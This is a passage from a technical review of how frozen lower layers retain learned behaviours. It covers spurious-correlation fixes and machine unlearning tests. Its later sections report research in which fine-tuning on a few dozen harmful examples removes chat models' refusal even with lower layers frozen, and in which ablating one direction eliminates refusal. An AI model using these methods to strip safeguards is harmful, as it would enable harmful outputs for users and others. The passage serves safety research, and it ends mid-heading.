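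Retraining more of the network on the balanced images didn't help. On Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers gave the same result as retraining one. Fine-tuning the whole ImageNet network on only the balanced images reached 89.3%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for this kind of problem.

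### The bird signal was already there

A test by Kirichenko and colleagues explains why so little retraining was enough. They showed birds on a plain gray background to an ordinary classifier whose head had not been retrained. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the original images. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its head also gave weight to the background.

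They also trained a network on Waterbirds images with balanced backgrounds from the start, which is a fairly good clean control. It scored 91.9% on the original test images. The successor with the new head scored 92.9% in a separate experiment with slightly different settings, so by this measure the old reliance on the background no longer had a visible effect.

Group DRO seems to work mainly through the head as well. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared an ordinary network, which scored 68.8% on its worst group, with a Group DRO network, which scored 90.6%. After they gave both networks new heads trained on balanced data, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the Group DRO network scored 90.0%. If Group DRO had improved how the lower layers represent birds, its network should have kept some of its lead.

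### The background signal is still there

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that retraining only the final layer leaves the unwanted cue as easy to read from the signals as before. Izmailov and colleagues trained a probe on the signals from a Waterbirds network to name the background instead of the bird, and the probe was right 91.4% of the time even in its worst group.

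The background signal seems to come mostly from ImageNet, not from training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same test on networks before and after Waterbirds training and found no consistent change. A clean control built on the same ImageNet weights would probably have the signal too, and the unwanted disposition was in how the head used it.

A new head may also keep relying on the background to some extent. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained two heads on the same frozen ImageNet network, one on ordinary photographs and one on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Changing the background changed the first head's prediction for 12.5% of images and the second head's for 7.6%.

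Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the Waterbirds result, with accuracy on waterbirds on land rising from 72.9% to 92.6%. They found clearer problems in a medical task that used photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a colored patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones did, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group.

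| Group | Accuracy with old head | Accuracy with new head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues count this as a large gain for the worst group because they track the group that originally did worst, malignant lesions without a patch. A different group now does worst, so the gain is smaller by the usual definition, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

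The successor is also much more accurate on both kinds of lesion when a patch is present. A classifier that ignored patches shouldn't show this pattern unless the images differed in some other way. Perhaps the new head learned to tell real patches, which appear only on benign lesions, from pasted ones, which appear only on malignant lesions. Le and colleagues didn't test this. They point instead to neurons that respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one. The new head dropped neurons that responded only to patches, but kept some of these mixed ones. This resembles the spam filter whose lower layers had already combined the two signals, so that no new head could fully separate them. The evidence for the mixed neurons comes from maps of where they respond in an image, and Le and colleagues admit these maps may be inaccurate.

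### How balanced do the data have to be?

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that a new head gave a significant gain only when its training data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the original training and for the head. For a fair comparison, they let the ordinary network train on the head's data too. Some researchers had previously reported that a new head helps even when its data are as skewed as the original set.

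Hill and colleagues argue that the earlier successes involved balancing that nobody had noticed. In one case, the extra Waterbirds images came from a set that was already more balanced. In another, a method called automatic feature reweighting gave each example a weight that depended on *p*, the probability the old model had assigned to the correct answer. Apart from a correction for the size of each class, the weight is proportional to

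e^(−γ*p*)

where γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 4, an image whose correct label got a probability of 10% counts about 25 times as much as one whose label got 90%. Waterbirds on land tend to be among the images the old model gets wrong, so they count for more without anyone having to label the backgrounds. The data still have to include cases where the cue misleads the old model.

Equal group sizes may not be enough if the test images differ from the balanced ones in some other way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the method of Kirichenko and colleagues did substantially worse on colored digits when the mix of images within a group changed. It also notes that Waterbirds mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, so differences of a point or two on that dataset may not mean much.

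### Can a new head avoid a cue nobody has identified?

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tried to do without any knowledge of the cue. Their method relies on a side effect of penalizing large weights, as developers commonly do when training a head. A signal that varies a lot from image to image needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score, so the penalty favors it. With the common squared penalty, the total cost is

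Σ *v*ₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the signals along direction *k*, and *v*ₖ is how strongly the head relies on that direction after adjusting for its variance. Relying equally on two directions with variances of 100 and 1 costs a hundred times less for the first. If the background varies more than the bird does, the head will tend to prefer the background.

Whitening rescales the signals so that every direction has the same variance, which removes the preference. In tests where the head's training data were still skewed, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points and also helped on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance signal, and that the classifier may need them for some sentences. So a developer can sometimes reduce reliance on an unknown cue, but only if the cue is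 among the signals that vary most.

### When the lower layers haven't learned enough

Waterbirds is an easy case in one respect, because a network trained on ImageNet has already learned a lot about birds. Izmailov and colleagues put a new head on an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of what a network's lower layers have learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained from random weights instead, a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 training images were too few to learn what birds look like. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, a network trained from random weights reached 85.0% with a new head.

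How well a new head works also depends on how closely the unwanted cue tracks the label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits whose color was linked to the label. When the color matched the label 80% of the time, a new head reached 93.8% accuracy on the worst group, close to the 94.5% of a control trained on digits without the link. When the color always matched, the new head raised accuracy on that group from 0% to 77.3%, about 17 points below the control.

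*Freeze then Train* (2022) offers a theoretical reason, based on a simplified two-layer network. Ordinary training is guaranteed to teach the lower layers the right feature well only when that feature follows the label more closely than the unwanted cue does. If the cue is more reliable in the training data, the lower layers may not learn the right feature well enough for any head to use.

A new head also changes some habits only partly. ImageNet classifiers tend to judge objects by texture, while people judge by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, an ordinary network went by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the network's head on images with the original textures removed. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

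### Language models

All the text results above come from BERT with a classification head, and they are less impressive than the image results. A chat model is a harder case, because its head scores every possible next word and an unwanted cue can affect many steps of reasoning before the answer appears. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of reasoning models directly instead of training a new head. They wanted the models to be less easily misled by changes to a problem, such as added irrelevant details.

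They compared each model's internal signals on 20 problems and on altered versions of them, then used the differences to find and suppress the unwanted features. Across five models, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on altered problems and 2 points on the originals. These results don't show whether a new head could have done the same. But like the bird experiments, the method requires someone to supply examples that separate the unwanted cue from the substance of the problem.

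## Image classifiers told to forget by retraining their last layers

A new head stopped the bird classifiers from relying on the background. The layers below could still detect it, but that did no harm. Some developers need more than a change in behavior. When people withdraw their photographs from a dataset, or a company finds corrupted examples in one, the developers want a model that behaves as if it had never seen those images. Researchers call this unlearning.

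The surest way to make a classifier forget images is to train a new model from random weights without them. This takes about as much computation as training the original, so researchers mostly use it as a control for less demanding methods. One such method, retraining only the last few layers, shows fairly directly how much the frozen layers retain.

### Two ways to retrain the last layers

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) defined two unlearning procedures in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. Both freeze all but the last *k* layers and train those layers on the data without the images to be forgotten.

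- EU-*k* (exact unlearning) resets the last *k* layers to random values and trains them from scratch.
- CF-*k* (catastrophic forgetting) continues training the last *k* layers from their current values. Networks tend to lose old skills when training moves on to other data, and CF-*k* relies on this tendency.

The word "exact" applies only to the top *k* layers. The layers below them keep the weights they learned from the full dataset, which includes the images to be forgotten. In the spam filter, EU-1 would be the new head that starts near zero, and CF-1 would be the old head that keeps its weight of −5 as long as the odd phrase never appears.

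Goel and colleagues meant these procedures as baselines and tools for analysis, not as finished unlearning methods. A researcher can vary *k* to see how far down the network the unwanted information goes.

### Cats labeled as dogs

In many earlier tests, researchers tried to make a classifier forget a whole category and then checked whether it still used that label. EU-1 passes this kind of test immediately, with scores like those of a network retrained from scratch. But the test is weak, because a head trained on data without a category learns not to choose it, regardless of what the lower layers detect.

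Goel and colleagues therefore designed the interclass confusion test, in which a network has to unlearn a confusion between two classes rather than a whole class. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and swapped the labels of 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs, out of 4,000 training images of each. Half the labels for each animal were then wrong, so the labels did not help distinguish cats from dogs. After training a 110-layer network on this data, they had each method forget the 4,000 mislabeled images and counted how often the resulting network still mistook one animal for the other.

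Mistakes on the 4,000 images themselves show that the network still remembers the wrong labels, while mistakes on new photographs show that it has learned to confuse the two categories in general. A second version of the test used 400 mislabeled images of maple and oak trees from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories. The table gives the number of confused images for CF-*k*.

| Network | Mislabeled cats and dogs (of 4,000) | New cats and dogs (of 2,000) | Mislabeled trees (of 400) | New trees (of 200) |
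|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 927 | 395 | 70 |
| CF-10 | 1,226 | 335 | 325 | 57 |
| CF-50 | 569 | 229 | 86 | 36 |
| Retrained from scratch | 390 | 184 | 64 | 31 |

Even the network retrained from scratch confuses some cats and dogs, so the relevant measure is the excess confusion over that control. For the mislabeled cats and dogs, CF-10 left about a third of the original excess and CF-50 left about 7%. For the trees, CF-10 left nearly four fifths. Changing only the last layer removed a small fraction of the information, even when Goel and colleagues reset that layer first.

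The lower layers probably hold the confusion much as they hold a latent backdoor. To fit the wrong labels, the original network had to represent certain cats similarly to dogs, so a new head confuses them too. Goel and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the steady improvement as *k* grew.

They also tried networks of 20 and 56 layers. The test could still detect the confusion after EU-*k* had reset almost 30% of the layers. Once EU-*k* had reset the upper half, they couldn't tell whether most of the information was gone or the test had become too insensitive to find it. CF-*k* did nearly as well as EU-*k* in half the training time, and neither made the networks noticeably worse at the other eight categories of CIFAR-10.

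How the original network was trained also matters. Some original networks were trained for half as long and on images with patches pasted in from other images. Both changes discourage memorization. Retraining the last 10 layers of these networks worked almost as well as retraining the last 50 layers of an ordinary one.

### Forgetting a category in 6.2 seconds

Whole-category tests remained common, and *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) showed how easy they are to pass. Its method, head distillation, freezes the encoder, meaning everything below the head, and trains the head to copy the original network's scores, except that the forgotten category's score is set to minus infinity.

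On an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, head distillation changed a single linear layer and took 6.2 seconds, compared with more than two and a half hours for retraining from scratch. The resulting network never put the forgotten category's images in that category. Jeon and colleagues also ran a membership inference test, which uses a network's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training data. Of the six unlearning methods they compared, head distillation came closest to the retrained network on this test and second closest on a measure of how well the outputs matched overall.

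Head distillation was one of the best unlearning methods by these measures, even though its encoder was identical to the original model's. Other methods with good scores may also change little below the head.

Jeon and colleagues gave each network a new random head, froze the encoder, and trained the head on a random 2% of the original data, about 1,000 images, of which roughly 100 were from the forgotten category. The new head recognized at most 41% of test images from that category when it used the retrained network's encoder, but more than 82% when it used the encoders from several unlearning methods. One of these methods gives the forgotten images random labels and continues training. Another, SalUn, does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images.

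Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked at how the head suppresses a category. In a well-trained classifier, the images of each category form a tight cluster in the signals just below the head, and the head's weights for that category point toward the center of the cluster. After unlearning, the forgotten category's cluster was usually still there, but its weights no longer pointed at it. For an idealized network whose clusters stay fixed, Gao and colleagues prove that one common method turns the weights right around:

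*w* = −(1 − γ)·μ

Here μ is the center of the forgotten cluster and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the forgotten category's weights point away from its own images, the classifier can't assign those images to it.

They then applied seven unlearning methods to the head alone. On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten category, all seven reduced accuracy on that category to 0.01% or less, while accuracy on the other nine stayed between 93% and 94.5%. Continued training on the remaining images left 47.7% accuracy on the forgotten category when it updated the whole network, compared with 0% when it updated only the head.

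### Measuring what the encoder retains

Training a new head tests only the signals at the top of the encoder. To include lower layers, Jeon and colleagues introduced the information difference index. It uses mutual information, which measures how much a layer's signals reduce uncertainty about a question. The question here is whether an image belongs to the forgotten category. Let *O*ₗ, *U*ₗ and *R*ₗ be the mutual information at layer *l* in the original network, the unlearned successor and the network retrained from scratch. Then

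index = Σ (*U*ₗ − *R*ₗ) / Σ (*O*ₗ − *R*ₗ)

Suppose the totals are 10 for the original, 6 for the retrained network and 7 for the successor. The index is (7 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.25, so a quarter of the removable information is left. The index is 1 if the successor's encoder holds as much information as the original's, as it does after head distillation, and 0 if it holds as much as the retrained network's.

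Scores can also fall outside this range. A successor with a negative score holds less information about the category than a network that never saw it. A negative score isn't necessarily good, since a network with random weights scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10. *Erase at the Core* (2026) interprets a score above 1 as a sign that the successor holds more information about the forgotten data than the original did.

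Mutual information is hard to calculate, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it. They freeze the network up to a given layer and train fresh copies of the layers above to separate the forgotten category from the rest. The estimate is higher when the fresh layers do this better. In practice, they add up the estimates from only the last two or three blocks of layers, because the original and retrained networks hardly differ in the earlier blocks.

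They used the index to compare EU-*k* and CF-*k* on two tasks: forgetting a CIFAR-10 category with the 18-layer network, and forgetting five of the 1,000 ImageNet categories with a 50-layer network. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 index | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet index | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 0 | 95.6% | 0 | 75.9% |
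| EU-5 | 0.528 | 95.3% | 0.183 | 71.2% |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | 93.6% | −0.051 | 65.8% |
| CF-5 | 0.675 | 95.5% | 0.701 | 74.2% |
| CF-10 | −0.060 | 95.0% | 0.608 | 72.3% |

All the successors had almost stopped predicting the forgotten labels, so they would all have passed an output test. On CIFAR-10, retraining the last five layers left more than half of the removable information, while retraining the last ten (CF-10) left none that the index could detect. CF-10 also lost less than one point of accuracy, making it the best last-layer retraining result in the table.

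EU-10's ImageNet result is also close to zero, but the method loses ten points of accuracy. Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index alone because a damaged network loses information about everything, including the forgotten categories. Later work adds checks for damage. *Erase at the Core* tests whether the frozen encoder can still help classify images from other collections. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) uses a probe to measure how far a method suppresses the forgotten category without degrading the signals for the others.

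#### Why a reset removed more on ImageNet

EU-5 left much less information about the forgotten categories than CF-5 did on ImageNet (0.183 compared with 0.701). EU-*k* resets the last layers, which discards whatever they held, so anything they later encode about those categories has to come through the frozen layers. CF-*k* starts from weights that already classify the remaining images well, so the errors and gradients are small and the old weights change little.

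But on ImageNet the two procedures got different amounts of training: EU-*k* went through the data five times and CF-*k* only twice. On CIFAR-10, each went through it 14 times. With more training, CF-*k* might have removed more on ImageNet. Some of the advantage of EU-*k* may also come from damage to the model, since five passes were too few to rebuild layers originally trained for 90.

Training every layer didn't reliably produce a low index either. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network gave an index of 0.102 after three passes through ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy compared with the retrained network. But after 25 passes through CIFAR-10, the index was still 0.671, about the same as for CF-5.

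#### Why five layers can mean different things

The last five layers are more than a quarter of an 18-layer network but only a tenth of a 50-layer one. Jeon and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on a 50-layer network and on a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Procedure | 18 layers | 50 layers | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-5 | 0.528 | 1.047 | 0.901 |
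| EU-10 | −0.349 | 0.757 | 0.268 |
| CF-5 | 0.675 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| CF-10 | −0.060 | 0.579 | 0.377 |

Retraining the last ten layers was enough for the smallest network but left most of the information in the 50-layer one. CF-5 on the 50-layer network even failed the output test, and the successor still recognized 82% of the images it was supposed to forget. The Vision Transformer results are harder to interpret because the "retrained" control started from weights trained on a huge ImageNet collection, which almost certainly included the forgotten category.

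Goel and colleagues found that results for networks of different depths agreed better when compared by the fraction of layers retrained. The data and the training schedule also matter. On a 50-layer network, EU-5 scored 1.047 on CIFAR-10 and 0.183 on ImageNet. On an 18-layer network, it scored 0.528 on CIFAR-10 and 0.064 on CIFAR-100. A value of *k* that worked for one classifier is therefore a poor guide to another.

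### How much would a clean network know?

In the test with 2% of the data, a new head on the retrained network's encoder recognized up to 41% of images in the forgotten category, well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the encoder had never been trained on that category. This is because layers that have learned to recognize dogs and horses are also useful for recognizing cats.

When Gao and colleagues trained probes on the full dataset, the effect was much larger. The table gives probe accuracy on the forgotten categories. NegGrad+ trains the network to do worse on the forgotten images while keeping its performance on the others. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

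| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 forgotten | CIFAR-100, 10 forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained from scratch | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

The second column shows why a probe needs a clean control, meaning a network that never saw the category. The control scored 85.2%, so the random-label method's score of 79% alone doesn't show that it failed to forget. The evidence of leftover information is much stronger for Tiny-ImageNet, where all three unlearned networks scored at least 24 points above the control. When a network never sees 20 categories, the rest of its training seems to make up for less of what it missed.

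The score also depends on how much data is used to train the probe. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network scored at most 41% with 2% of the data and 77.4% with all of it. There is no fixed passing score, so the successor and the control need the same probe and training images.

#### Recovering a category from five images

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, showed that recovering a forgotten category may not take any training. They ran five images from the category through the frozen encoder, averaged the outputs, and replaced the head's weights for that category with the average. Where necessary, they mixed in some of the old weights to keep accuracy on the other categories from falling by more than about one point.

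On CIFAR-10, this restored accuracy on the forgotten training images to 99.98% for a method called Boundary Expand and 95.3% for SalUn. The control, a network retrained from scratch, reached 58.7% after the same procedure. The random-label method reached 64.1%, only about five points higher than the control, so most of its recovery is weak evidence of what the network retained.

Ha and colleagues also propose a defense that scatters the forgotten images instead of leaving them in a cluster. The defense cut the attack's success to 0.24%, far below the control. Scattering should defeat an attack that relies on an average, but a trained probe might still find the category because it doesn't need a tight cluster.

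Attackers may not have even five images. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests whether someone can recover a category using only the published model and synthetic inputs, and reports the result alongside ordinary probe accuracy. This test is more realistic when developers publish a model's weights but keep the training data private.

#### A different network may not be a leaky one

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) argues for measuring how far a successor's internal signals are from those of the original and retrained networks, without training a new head. But even two networks trained on the same data differ, which makes these distances hard to interpret. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten networks from scratch with different random seeds to estimate how much clean networks vary.

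A similarity score of 1 means that two networks arrange the same images in the same way. On images of the forgotten category, pairs of clean networks averaged about 0.80. The seven unlearning methods scored between 0.017 and 0.630, all outside the normal range for clean networks.

A relearning test shows that this difference doesn't always mean the information is still there. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned each network on five images from the forgotten category and counted the passes it needed to reach 90% accuracy on that category.

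| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other categories afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the category faster than the clean networks and lost less accuracy on the others, which is good evidence that they had retained some information about that category. SCRUB was fastest, but its networks ended up misclassifying every image from the other categories, so its speed isn't evidence that they had retained anything useful. Amnesiac never recovered the category, although its similarity score of 0.087 was among the furthest from the clean networks. A developer judging by similarity alone would have rejected Amnesiac in favor of SSD, which scored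 0.603 but relearned the category.

### Is a category a fair stand-in for a disposition?

A category is easier to remove from a network's outputs than most learned behaviors. None of the remaining images has the forgotten label, so training lowers that label's score on all of them and the head soon stops outputting it. But a backdoor produces labels that the network must still give for other images, as did the bird classifiers' reliance on the background. To remove a behavior like that, training has to change when the network gives a label while keeping the label in use.

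Inside the network, a category may be harder to remove. Any encoder that recognizes animals well will respond usefully to cats, even if it has never seen one. Ha and colleagues note that retraining from scratch removes the influence of particular examples rather than knowledge of a concept. A clean network is less likely to respond strongly to an arbitrary trigger, so if a probe finds such a response in a successor, that is usually better evidence of inheritance than the successor's ability to recognize cats.

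The interclass confusion test comes closest to modeling an unwanted disposition, because the original network has learned to give wrong answers that its successor can still give. But the retraining data include 2,000 correctly labeled cats and as many dogs, from which the upper layers can learn the right answers. Clean data contain no examples of the correct response to a hidden trigger. The test also assumes that the developer knows exactly which images caused the problem, but someone who downloads a predecessor may never have seen its training data.

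## Refusal in chat models when the lower layers are frozen

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and want that behavior to last, unlike the information in the image classifiers, which developers wanted to remove. But further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal. If intact lower layers were enough to preserve a disposition, freezing them during that training would protect refusal.

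### The depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues, who froze the bottom 18 layers of a Llama chat model, ran the same experiment on six models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on Llama), OLMo-2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They fine-tuned each model on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models refused at least 91% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, before fine-tuning and at most 6% after 100 examples.

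To find where in the network this damage could be undone, Lee and colleagues ran the original model and the damaged one side by side on the same text. At one layer, they overwrote the damaged model's signals with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new word of the answer. The damaged model's remaining layers then produced the output. If the original model computes *g*(*h*(*x*)) and the damaged one computes *g*′(*h*′(*x*)), this combination computes

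*g*′(*h*(*x*))

When the swap happens low in the network, most of the damaged layers are still above it and the model complies with the request. Higher up, refusal returns quite suddenly. On Llama, original signals at layer 12 brought refusal to at most 5%, but at layer 15 they brought it to between 77% and 91%. (Layer numbers start at 0, and ranges cover three training runs.)

The recovery depth is the lowest tested layer at which a swap produces at least half the refusal rate of a swap at the last layer. It was about halfway up the network in Llama, Tulu and both OLMo models, 65% of the way up in Qwen and 81% in Yi.

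A swap might also cause refusals just by confusing the model. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama by inserting the original model's signals for an unrelated harmless prompt, which never produced more than 10% refusal. In the middle layers, signals for a different harmful prompt produced about half the normal recovery. The recovery therefore depends on what the signals represent, including some details of the request.

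These results seem to suggest that protecting the lower layers should protect refusal. The damaged upper layers still produce refusals when they receive the original signals, so the important damage must be in the lower layers.

### Freezing everything up to that depth

Lee and colleagues tested this by freezing every layer up to about the recovery depth and repeating the training with 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top instead. The table also shows how often Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated the answers unsafe.

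| Model | Lower layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal after, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
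| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Refusal nearly disappeared in all six models, although at least half of each network's layers were unchanged. Freezing the upper layers instead left refusal at 7% or less.

The unsafe column suggests a smaller loss of caution than the refusal rate does. An answer counts as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" near the start, and some answers withheld help without one. Asked for a program to steal company data, the frozen Llama model replied that creating such a program "is highly illegal and unethical." Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe but that had no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30% when the lower layers were frozen. Two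 thirds of these answers included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Some caution therefore remained after freezing, especially in OLMo-2-13B, but very little remained in Llama.

#### Why the defense failed

The swap test used upper layers *g*′ from a training run that could change the whole network. That run did much of its damage to refusal in the lower layers, so *g*′ did not have to comply when given the original signals. When *h* is frozen, training can reduce its error only by changing the upper layers, so it produces different upper layers, *g*″, which comply even though *h*(*x*) is intact. The recovery depth shows where one training run damaged refusal, but another run can damage it in different layers.

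Lee and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the recovery depth again after training with frozen layers. In Llama, it moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, about ten layers above the frozen layers. When they froze only the bottom six layers, the depth stayed at layer 15 because the original route was still open. In the other five models, the new recovery depth was two to nine layers above the frozen layers.

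Training only the top layer was enough to cut refusal to 13% or less in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. In Qwen, at most 3% of the resulting answers were unsafe, so the model lost its usual refusals without becoming much more harmful. The OLMo models kept refusing more often, and the larger one still refused at least 90% of requests.

Training only the bottom four layers also reduced refusal, to 32% or less in all six models. Refusal seems to depend on a series of layers, and damage at almost any point in the series can break it.

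### Freezing helps when harmful examples are few

After Llama was trained on five harmful examples, its refusal rate fell to 5% or less if all layers were trainable. The rate stayed at 91% to 96% with the lower layers frozen, but fell to 16% to 24% with the upper layers frozen. Freezing the lower layers still protected refusal at ten examples, but this protection had collapsed by 25.

With its lower layers frozen, OLMo-2-7B still refused at least 95% of requests after training on 25 examples. Tulu and Qwen kept part of their refusal behavior after the same number of examples. On Yi, freezing the upper layers preserved refusal almost as well as freezing the lower ones, so which layers were frozen may not have mattered. OLMo-2-13B couldn't be compared because training on five or ten examples didn't remove its refusal even with no layers frozen.

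Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on sets of 100 examples in which most were ordinary instructions.

| Harmful examples | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, lower layers frozen | Refusal, upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 of 100 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 of 100 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The model with frozen lower layers still learned the ordinary task. Freezing could therefore help a company that fine-tunes models for customers whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't stop a customer who can choose how many harmful examples to include.

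The limit probably exists because changing the lower and middle layers is the easiest way to remove refusal. A few examples do not train the upper layers enough to remove it another way, but more examples do.

### Recognition without refusal

Models that have lost refusal can still represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Lee and colleagues trained probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to the damaged versions, which had been trained with no layers frozen. On Llama, the probes' ranking scores were 0.892 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. Across all six models, the scores after 100 harmful training examples ranged from 0.750 to 0.995.

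Part of this recognition comes from the words in the requests. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.834 to 0.846. The probes scored above that range in 67 of 72 tests, so they usually detected more than word frequencies. The earlier comparison with unaligned base models showed that most of the recognition came from pretraining. Alignment raised the scores by only 0.026 to 0.043.

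The damaged models still ranked requests well, but the old cutoff between harmful and harmless often stopped working. In 49 of the 72 tests, a probe with its original cutoff classified at most 60% of requests correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The scores had shifted together, as if the spam filter had subtracted 5 from *a* for every message. Spam would still score higher than legitimate mail, but the filter would stop blocking it.

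A shift of this kind might explain part of the lost refusal when all layers can change. It can't explain all of it, because the models stopped refusing even when the lower layers were frozen and could not shift. The upper layers can learn to respond differently to the same signal.

Other tests on the original models show that refusal depends on the top of the network. Refusal corresponds fairly closely to one direction, a particular weighted combination of a model's internal signals. Removing that direction from every layer cut the refusal rate from 92–99% to 2–6%, and removing it at the final layer alone eliminated refusal. The lower layers can detect a harmful request, but the model refuses only if the refusal signal reaches the output.

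### Moving refusal by moving weights

Another way to locate refusal is to copy weights from a model that refuses into one that doesn't. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models. They paired a Qwen-based DeepSeek model with RealSafe, a version with extra safety training, and Llama-3.1-8B with a safety-trained relative. They tested the hybrids mostly on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model in the pair answered.

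A hybrid with the aligned model's lower half and the base model's upper half comes close to testing whether aligned lower layers are enough for refusal. In the RealSafe pair, neither aligned half was enough on its own. The hybrid with the aligned lower half refused 24 of 100 harmful prompts, and the one with the aligned upper half refused 44. The complete aligned model refused all 100 because of how Zong and colleagues chose the prompts.

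In the Llama pair, by contrast, the lower half carried over refusal on 30 of 90 prompts across three test sets, and the upper half on only 2. The lower half's results ranged from 2 of 30 prompts in one set to 18 of 30 in another. So the half that carries more refusal depends on the pair, and perhaps on how each model learned to refuse. The Llama models may also differ in more than safety training, since the aligned one seems to descend from a version that had already learned to follow instructions.

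In both pairs, the type of weight mattered more consistently. A Transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP part, which processes each word's signals separately. A hybrid with the MLP weights of all layers from RealSafe refused 61 of the 100 harmful prompts, while one with the attention weights refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, so excessive caution carried over too.

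Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that increased refusal the most. They added layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. On the larger RealSafe test, that block alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100. Adding the others one at a time raised the total to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, and the last block lowered it to 61. Refusal is somewhat concentrated in those middle layers, but most of the effect depends on combining them with other blocks.

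Copying places layers next to others they weren't trained with, so a layer that helps the aligned model refuse can have little effect in a hybrid, or even reduce refusal. The last block's negative effect therefore doesn't show that the block works against refusal in the aligned model. These experiments show which weights can bring refusal into a base model, but they don't show which weights an aligned model needs to keep refusing.

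### Safety layers

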